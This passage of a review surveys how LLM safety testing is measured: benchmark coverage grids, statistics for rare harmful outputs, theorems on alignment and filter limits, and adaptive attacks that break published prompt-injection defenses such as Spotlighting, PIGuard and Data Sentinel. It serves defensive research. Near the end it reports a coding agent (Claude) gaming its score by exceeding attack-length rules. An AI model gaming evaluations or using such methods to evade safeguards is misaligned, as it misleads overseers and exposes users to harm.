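| Each attacker's aim | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Each aim combined with each way past a defense | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| The same, with the harmful-text row split and both halves tested | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| The same 24 cells, each split into four with only one part tested | 6 of 96 | 6% |

Iyer and colleagues also measured coverage by attack type and found that about 80% of their 507 types fall in the six covered cells. The share is this high because researchers have concentrated on much the same attacks as the benchmark designers. The team prefers the 25% figure, arguing that the number of published types reflects research attention rather than danger. That is a fair objection to the 80% figure, but the 25% figure weights every cell equally, and nobody has shown that the cells are equally dangerous.

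The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it agreed with the first on the exact cell for 80.5% of them. AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the cell for stealing information through planted instructions, yet none of the 507 types is in that cell. The list is still growing. Iyer and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five newly reported attacks adds something to it.

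A benchmark's measured coverage can depend heavily on how attacks are classified. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 330 attacks on personal assistant agents, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files from one task to the next. The benchmark covers 100 of the 108 possible pairs of nine kinds of risk and 12 attack strategies, or 93%. But the researchers also classify attacks by which of five kinds of file they involve, and by whether they plant malicious instructions there or exploit instructions already planted. This increases the number of possible combinations to 1,080. Only 300 of the attacks involve these files, so the benchmark covers at most 28% of the combinations.

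Their results also show that a model may still be vulnerable to attacks in a covered cell. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new attacks, which plant instructions in an agent's files, succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 62.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models ran in the assistant OpenClaw. Many of the new attacks would probably belong in a cell that Iyer and colleagues mark as covered because, like AgentDojo's, they use planted text to make an agent misuse its tools.

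### What grids are still good for

A grid can help compare two attackers even when its total is arbitrary, if both attack the same target and are scored on the same grid. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from two versions of ASPIRE, another automated attacker. The version that only refined what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The version that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. A developer who wanted to learn about as many weaknesses as possible would choose the second, without needing to know how many exist in total.

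Counting attacks for each pair of risk and strategy can also direct a search. Li and colleagues found that, without guidance, a generator tends to repeat a few pairs, so their system keeps a tally for each one and instructs the generator to favor the less-used pairs. The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 pairs when the attacks exploited planted instructions, and more than 65 when they planted the instructions.

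Empty cells are perhaps the most useful part of a grid, because an empty cell is a definite omission no matter how the other cells are drawn. The whole bottom row of Iyer and colleagues' grid is empty, since none of the six benchmarks they audited tests for service disruption. They cite a published attack that makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as usual while still giving correct answers. A judge that reads only the answers would miss this attack, so a benchmark for this row would also have to record how many tokens each request used, how long it took and what it cost.

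## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 attacks on a new model and the judge flags none of the replies. The model's failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails on one attack in 10,000, for example, has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 attacks without a failure. The clean result rules out only failure rates high enough that at least one failure would have been almost certain.

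If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n attacks with no successes, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 failed attacks, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to a million successes in a billion attacks. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion attacks with no successes.

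This calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the queries the model will face after release. A hundred attempts at each of 30 requests make 3,000 trials, but the developer learns very little about requests outside those 30.

Trying each request only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest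 rates of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the additional failures are probably harmless replies that the study's judge marked as harmful.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Software testers face the same problem when a fuzzer finds no bugs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose fuzzer could help certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk (the probability that failures remain after testing has stopped finding them) was acceptable. The company's researchers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

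Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a better method from ecologists, who can't catch every insect in a rain forest and have to estimate how many species they have missed. In his analogy, each test input is an insect, and the behavior it triggers, such as a path through the program's code, is its species. The main tool is an estimate that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once in n inputs, the probability that the next input belongs to a new species is about

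f₁ / n.

This is because any of the n inputs could have come last. The last input would have been a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

Suppose a tester sends the homework tutor 1,000 attacks and sorts the replies into kinds, such as flat refusals, hints and changes of subject. No reply gives away an answer, but 12 kinds appear only once. The next attack has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind of reply. A reply that gave away an answer would be a new kind, so the chance of getting one should be at most about 1.2%.

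The rule of three gives a tighter limit for that particular failure, 0.3%. But the Good–Turing estimate also covers kinds of reply that the tester hadn't thought of, and the same counts can be used to estimate how many kinds remain. If f₁ kinds were seen exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) kinds are still unseen. With 12 kinds seen once and four seen twice, that makes 18. This estimate partly makes up for the lack of a known total in coverage measures for language models. As with the cells of a grid, however, the tester decides what counts as a separate kind, and finer distinctions would produce a larger estimate.

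Böhme tested such estimates by running the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as testing continued, even though AFL chooses new inputs based on earlier ones. They can still be badly wrong for small samples. If every kind of reply seen so far has appeared at least twice, f₁/n is zero, but a new kind could still appear. The estimates also apply only to failures that the tester's checks can recognize.

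### When the attacker searches differently

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both predict what will happen if the same search continues, but they are little help in predicting the results of a different search. Blind guessing at the label printer's three characters will almost certainly find nothing in 3,000 tries, and the rule of three correctly puts its success rate below 0.1%. That limit does not apply to the coverage-guided fuzzer, which needs only about 2,300 tries on average.

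Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in a language model when they tested Spotlighting. Adaptive search succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 1% for stock attacks. Running thousands more stock attacks would have made the 1% estimate more precise without revealing that adaptive search could do far better.

More statistics can't solve this problem, because a sample of one attacker's prompts contains no information about how another attacker will choose theirs. A developer can only try to make the test resemble a real attack, or use the strongest search available and assume that outsiders won't do much better. That assumption becomes weaker as outsiders get better tools.

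### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A tester can more reasonably ask what the same attacker would achieve with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called SABER, which predicts the share of harmful requests that an attacker will break within N attempts at each. The formula for N equal attempts doesn't work here, because some requests are much harder to break than others.

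SABER gives each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ, and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The density at θ is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1),

and the average of θ is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply toward zero, which means that many requests are very hard to break.

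A request with success chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To find the average survival rate, one multiplies the density by this factor and adds up over all values of θ. The multiplication only changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is a ratio of two standard integrals:

share unbroken after N attempts = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the total area under the curve for the given exponents. When N is large, this is approximately

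[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α therefore determines how quickly the unbroken share shrinks.

The table compares two sets of requests with the same average success rate of 5% per attempt. In one, every request has exactly that chance. In the other, the chances follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5.

| Attempts per request | Broken if all requests are equal | Broken under Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
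|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 97% |

Under the Beta distribution, about 11% of requests have a success chance below one in 1,000, and these account for most of the requests still unbroken at the bottom of the table. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would find 29% of the requests unbroken and might conclude that the model handles them safely, but two-thirds of them would break within 1,000 attempts.

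To use SABER, a tester makes perhaps 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. In the version that Feng and colleagues found most accurate in most cases, the tester then multiplies the measured share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to predict the share that will still be unbroken after N attempts. In the example, 29% × (100/1,000)^0.5 is about 9%, so the tester would predict that 91% of requests will break within 1,000 attempts, close to the exact answer of 90%.

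The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attackers, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats a request that failed all 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

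Comparing attacks after only a few attempts can also mislead about which is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. It overtook ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt, and within 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges.

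In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the assumption that α stays fixed as the number of attempts grows. In his model, the success chances follow a roughly log-normal distribution, in which extremely resistant requests are much rarer than under a Beta distribution. The share of unbroken requests then shrinks faster and faster, so a curve with a fixed α eventually underestimates the danger. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each prompt, the model predicted success rates for up to 10,000. SABER's errors are consistent with this criticism, since its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, and too high in two.

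Biroli's experiments used five open models with at most nine billion parameters. They mostly altered prompts by adding noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model, which an outsider can't do. Both methods also assume that attempts are independent. Biroli notes that his model doesn't apply to attackers such as GCG and PAIR, which use the result of one attempt to choose the next.

SABER also needs some successful attempts. If every attempt at every request fails, the best-fitting curve puts every request's chance of success at practically zero, and SABER predicts that no number of attempts will work. It can therefore help interpret a search that finds few successful attacks, but not one that finds none.

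### Forecasts before the first failure

A tester who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs learns more than one who sees only refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to measure how close each query came to producing a harmful reply. They call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million may produce only refusals in any practical test.

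The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict how high the elicitation probability would be for the most dangerous of a very large number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, to argue that −ln Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows by a constant factor. They estimated that factor from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test.

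Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰), and the most dangerous in 1,000 about one in 3,000 (e⁻⁸). The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 0.8. If that pattern continues, the probability will be about one in 600 (e^−6.4) for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the most dangerous in a million.

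Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

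They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is over 99%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that without generating thousands of replies. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the figures understate the chance of a harmful reply. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a reply with that keyword.

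The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues think this may be reasonable for ordinary use, where a developer can test on past queries, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, because generating enough queries to check larger ones would cost too much. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion depends on the pattern holding over a further thousandfold increase that nobody has checked.

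### Learning from an unsafe version of the model

Developers have another way to study rare failures, which is to make a version of the model that fails often. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample k replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimated failure rate of the original is

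(1/k) × (sum of the weights of the harmful replies).

Suppose the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of the harmful replies in the sample. Each harmful reply then gets a weight of 0.001. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

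The researchers made the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal states that made refusals less likely. If the vector was too strong, the unsafe version wrote replies that the original would almost never write, and the estimates became unreliable. They therefore used an automatic search to choose the vector's strength, how much to blend the two models' predictions, and when to let the original model finish the reply, measured in tokens. For most requests, 1,000 samples drawn this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 samples from the original model.

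A more efficient way to estimate small probabilities let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a request matters. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to disguise them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous paraphrase. Thousands of refusals of one wording are therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse even the same request worded differently.

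Their estimates for 30% of these paraphrases accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups. This makes prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests. The smallest estimates are also impossible to check by ordinary sampling. One was five in a trillion, and 10,000 samples can't distinguish that from one in a million.

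Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They did this by mixing the two models' logits, the scores a language model gives to every possible next token. As the blend moved toward the original model, the logarithm of the rate at which it complied with a harmful request fell in roughly a straight line. If a blend that is 60% original complies 10% of the time, a 70% blend 1% and an 80% blend 0.1%, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

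Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, trying to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separates the two groups of requests, which is easier than estimating each failure rate correctly. It also used only one small model, and they warn that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

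These methods suit developers much better than outside testers. Importance sampling with a vector added to the model's internal states requires white-box access, and blending requires the logits of both versions. Angell and colleagues also tested their method only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations.

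### What theory says about perfect safeguards

Two sets of theorems give reasons to doubt that enough training and filtering would leave nothing for a search to find, although both depend on strong assumptions.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part has a weight α, which may be tiny but is greater than zero (this α and the β below are unrelated to SABER's). A prompt increases the ill-behaved part's share of the mixture if that part would be more likely than the well-behaved part to write the prompt's text, just as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicted it.

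The researchers assume that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text becomes, so that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies its odds by about e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, values within the ranges the researchers estimated for Llama models. After four such sentences, the odds are about one to two, and after five they are about 70 to one in favor of the ill-behaved part. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of length

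(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

brings the model's average behavior within ε of a bad level that the ill-behaved part always reaches. Behavior here is a score from −1 to 1, and length is in sentences.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes bad behavior much rarer adds little protection. In the example, making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 1.4 sentences. Having the model write 1,000 replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds the same amount. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that refusal training can lower α but raise β, which makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

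The researchers tested the theory on a Llama 2 chat model, using a version trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. Prompts written by that version changed the chat model's behavior after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But nobody can extract the true ill-behaved part of a model, and the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find the right prompt without it. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, and doesn't consider separate filters or account monitoring. It wouldn't apply if a developer removed a behavior completely, so that α was zero, but a search that finds nothing can't establish that, because it can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

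*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether filters can make up for an unsafe model. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. These puzzles are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. An attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time could solve it and carry out the request, but a much faster filter couldn't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

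Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some attacker for which every filter significantly faster than the model fails. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The speed condition is realistic, since developers want filters to use little compute. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Testing that model with ordinary prompts would not reveal the hidden attack, no matter how many trials a developer ran.

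Filters on the model's replies have an easier task, because a harmful reply may be recognizable even if the prompt wasn't. Ball and colleagues agree that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, but their theorem about replies concerns cases where it isn't, such as a business plan whose harmful effects nobody can see from the text. They construct a model and a definition of harm for which even a filter with more computing time than the model can't tell harmful replies from safe ones. They prove a similar result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, assuming text can be watermarked robustly enough.

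They conclude from these results that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That claim is broader than the theorems support, because proving that some models defeat every fast filter doesn't show that the models people use do. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. The theorems also don't apply to activation classifiers like OpenAI's, which could in principle detect the hidden request once the model has solved the puzzle.

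## Do published defenses hold when the attacker adapts to them?

The models in Ball and colleagues' proofs are contrived, so the proofs don't show how well a real defense would work. Researchers can find out by attacking the defense, as they did with image classifiers for a decade before chatbots became widespread. An adversarial image differs from an ordinary one too slightly for a person to notice, yet a classifier gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against such images that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven seemed strong because they deprived the attacker of useful gradients, in some cases by first passing the image through a cleaning step that has none. The researchers ran that step as usual but calculated gradients as if it left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. With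 this and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Researchers proposing new defenses responded by running adaptive tests of their own. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 of the recent defenses they selected. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed image defenses to be ineffective.

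### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Language model defenses began to follow the same pattern. Early in 2025, Zhan and colleagues broke eight published defenses against planted instructions, with attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each, according to a summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). That October, Nasr and colleagues released the broadest test so far, covering 12 defenses of four types.

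Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to make the model refuse known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a second model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

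The researchers chose whichever attacker they thought most likely to beat each defense:

- The gradient attacker was ordinary GCG, which they used only on RPO.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a model without safety training that had been given the method section of the defense's paper. It made five attempts per session, with a score after each, and learned from 32 sessions on each test case.
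- The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the 12 defenses were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. AgentDojo's stock attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and search raised it to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, and the defense did not detect the attack. Participants in the contest beat all 40 challenges.

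Data Sentinel also shows how an attacker gets past uninformative refusals. The attacker's early attempts all failed with similarly low scores. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved quickly.

The table gives the search results for the other defenses, all tested in AgentDojo. "Stock" is the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with the defense on.

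| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
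| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

The GPT-5 Mini columns contain the strongest evidence against static tests. The stock attack never worked on that model, even with no defense, while search broke the undefended model 75% of the time. A static test on GPT-5 Mini could therefore have shown a zero attack success rate for a useless defense.

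The choice of model can mislead in the same way even when the stock attack sometimes works. The 1% rate for Spotlighting mentioned earlier came from tests on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the stock attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

Static tests also favor defenses trained on attacks like those in the test. A filter trained on published attacks may score well on similar ones only because it recognizes their wording. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

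In later measurements, adaptive attacks still succeed more often than static ones, but the gap is smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive one. With the adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small open model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a model attack agents over several rounds in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the first round, before the attacker had seen any response, the success rate was 0% to 1%.

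Static testing remains common. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a new jailbreak defense on fixed attacks from an attacker unaware of the defense. It acknowledges this more openly than many earlier papers did, and makes no claim about the harder case of an attacker who knows the rule the defense applies.

### How much the twelve failures prove

When the search attacks run by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, they needed few queries. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. But real attackers may get less feedback than the study assumed. When attacking a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see.

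Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses with a much more limited attacker, which had six rounds to revise each injection and learned only how often each version worked. PIGuard, which had blocked every stock attack, let through 28.0% of the adapted ones on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap between 4.6% and the 71% in the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra feedback and queries. The gap does suggest that some defenses that fail against a strong attacker still stop many weaker ones.

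Ma and colleagues also object that Nasr and colleagues often had a person help generate the attacks, which makes the test hard to reproduce or repeat at scale. This objection clearly applies to the contest, but it applies less to the search attacker, which ran without human guidance once the researchers had written its instructions.

Another objection is that companies combine defenses, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested them one at a time. They did test some pairs by running the outer defenses on MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. PIGuard's failure rate was 61% on ordinary Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign, so the second layer didn't prevent more attacks. But the median number of queries rose from 45 to 93. The experiment didn't limit how many queries an attacker could make, but if something else does, such as account monitoring, a layer that roughly doubles the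 number needed may be worth having.

The figures also can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested each one as its original paper did, and those tests differ. Even within AgentDojo, the results depend heavily on the underlying model. Search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but haven't shown it. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed, so some of its resistance may come from blocking text of all kinds.

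Finally, the study left out defenses that commit the agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. These defenses might have done better than the ones tested.

### Defenses that have survived so far

The omitted defenses put the safeguard outside the model, where it restricts what the model can do even if the model tries to follow a malicious instruction. If, in OpenAI's browser example, a separate program had allowed the agent to read mail and set an automatic reply but not to send new messages, the planted email could have fooled the model without any resignation letter going out. An attacker can't get past such a rule with more persuasive wording.

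Progent, one of these systems, checks each use of a tool against a list of permitted actions. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted data from controlling important actions. All three largely held up in Ma and colleagues' tests. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% when there was no defense. ROPE's result isn't independent, because four of the researchers also designed ROPE.

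DRIFT, a similar system, also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attack to DRIFT raised its success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent separately on a small open model. Stock attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack, aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules, succeeded 2.6% of the time. This attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the stock ones. The researchers suggest that disguising the instruction as harmless may have made the agent less likely to follow it. They used a single handwritten template, and their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They consider the result consistent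 with such defenses being harder to beat, but not proof of it.

This protection can reduce the number of tasks a system completes and increase the computation it needs. In the same experiment, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller drop in task completion for Progent, at most seven percentage points when there was no attack. However, CaMeL had the largest drop of the ten defenses on four of five models.

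The loss is hard to avoid when a user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. On requests like that, PIGuard failed 54.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT held up on the open-ended requests, but often by limiting the agent to reading, so it can't do most of the tasks on the list.

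Simple checks in ordinary code have also held up against adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked each reply in the application's own code leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02%. However, that bound would apply only to this attacker, and it assumes that attempts are independent, which adaptive attempts are not.

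*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves mathematically that untrusted text can't authorize an action in its system, and none of the adaptive attackers it tested could authorize one. The system also tries to keep injected instructions out of the model's answers, but that part has no proof and did somewhat worse under adaptive attack.

All these defenses protect something a program can define exactly, such as a permitted action or a known secret. That makes them much less useful against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is in the text of the answer. CaMeL likewise isn't designed to stop injections that only make an agent write a misleading summary.

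### Attack algorithms written by coding agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needed an attack designed for it. If that were still true, independent testing would always lag behind new defenses because it would depend on a few experts' time. In early 2025, AI agents were only beginning to do this work. Agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke up to 75% of image defenses rewritten as teaching exercises, but at most 21% of those in researchers' original code.

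A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported agents that improved on the best human-designed attack algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, the code and scores of 33 published white-box algorithms. They also gave it a program that tests new algorithms under a fixed compute limit. The agent wrote an algorithm, examined its score and tried again, about a hundred times per run.

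One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 48% of those requests. Two runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

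In the other experiment, the agent practiced by trying to make three small models print random tokens. Its best algorithm then made the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign print a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases. The best existing algorithm succeeded in 82% of them, even after an automatic program had tuned 25 algorithms with 100 trials each. Nasr and colleagues had called gradient attacks unreliable, but this result suggests that much of the unreliability came from the algorithms available at the time.

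The agents invented little, mostly combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting settings. They did far worse when given only GCG to start from. They also gamed the score. In one run, Claude began doing this after about 95 versions, for instance by trying many random starting points and making the attack string longer than the rules allowed. These gains disappeared on the held-out requests.

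*Claudini* proposes that attacks of this kind become the minimum test for any new defense. This makes sense as a way to reject weak claims. The agent doesn't need an attack expert to direct it, and Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, did about as well as Claude, so researchers don't depend on one company's product.

Passing a test based on *Claudini*'s algorithms isn't enough to show that a defense holds. The algorithms follow gradients, so a defense could pass by making its gradients useless while remaining easy to beat in other ways, a weakness that image defenses exposed in 2018. The algorithms also need the model's weights, which rules out most commercial products. Nasr and colleagues' search, which doesn't need weights, had already beaten MetaSecAlign 96% of the time in AgentDojo, usually within a few dozen queries. A better minimum test would include both gradient-based attacks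 and searches that work without weights.

The MetaSecAlign result is also not really an adaptive attack, because the agent never saw that model while developing the algorithm. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* comes closer to the kind of adaptive attack Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In that paper, coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out what each defense assumed, and wrote attacks tailored to it. Success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

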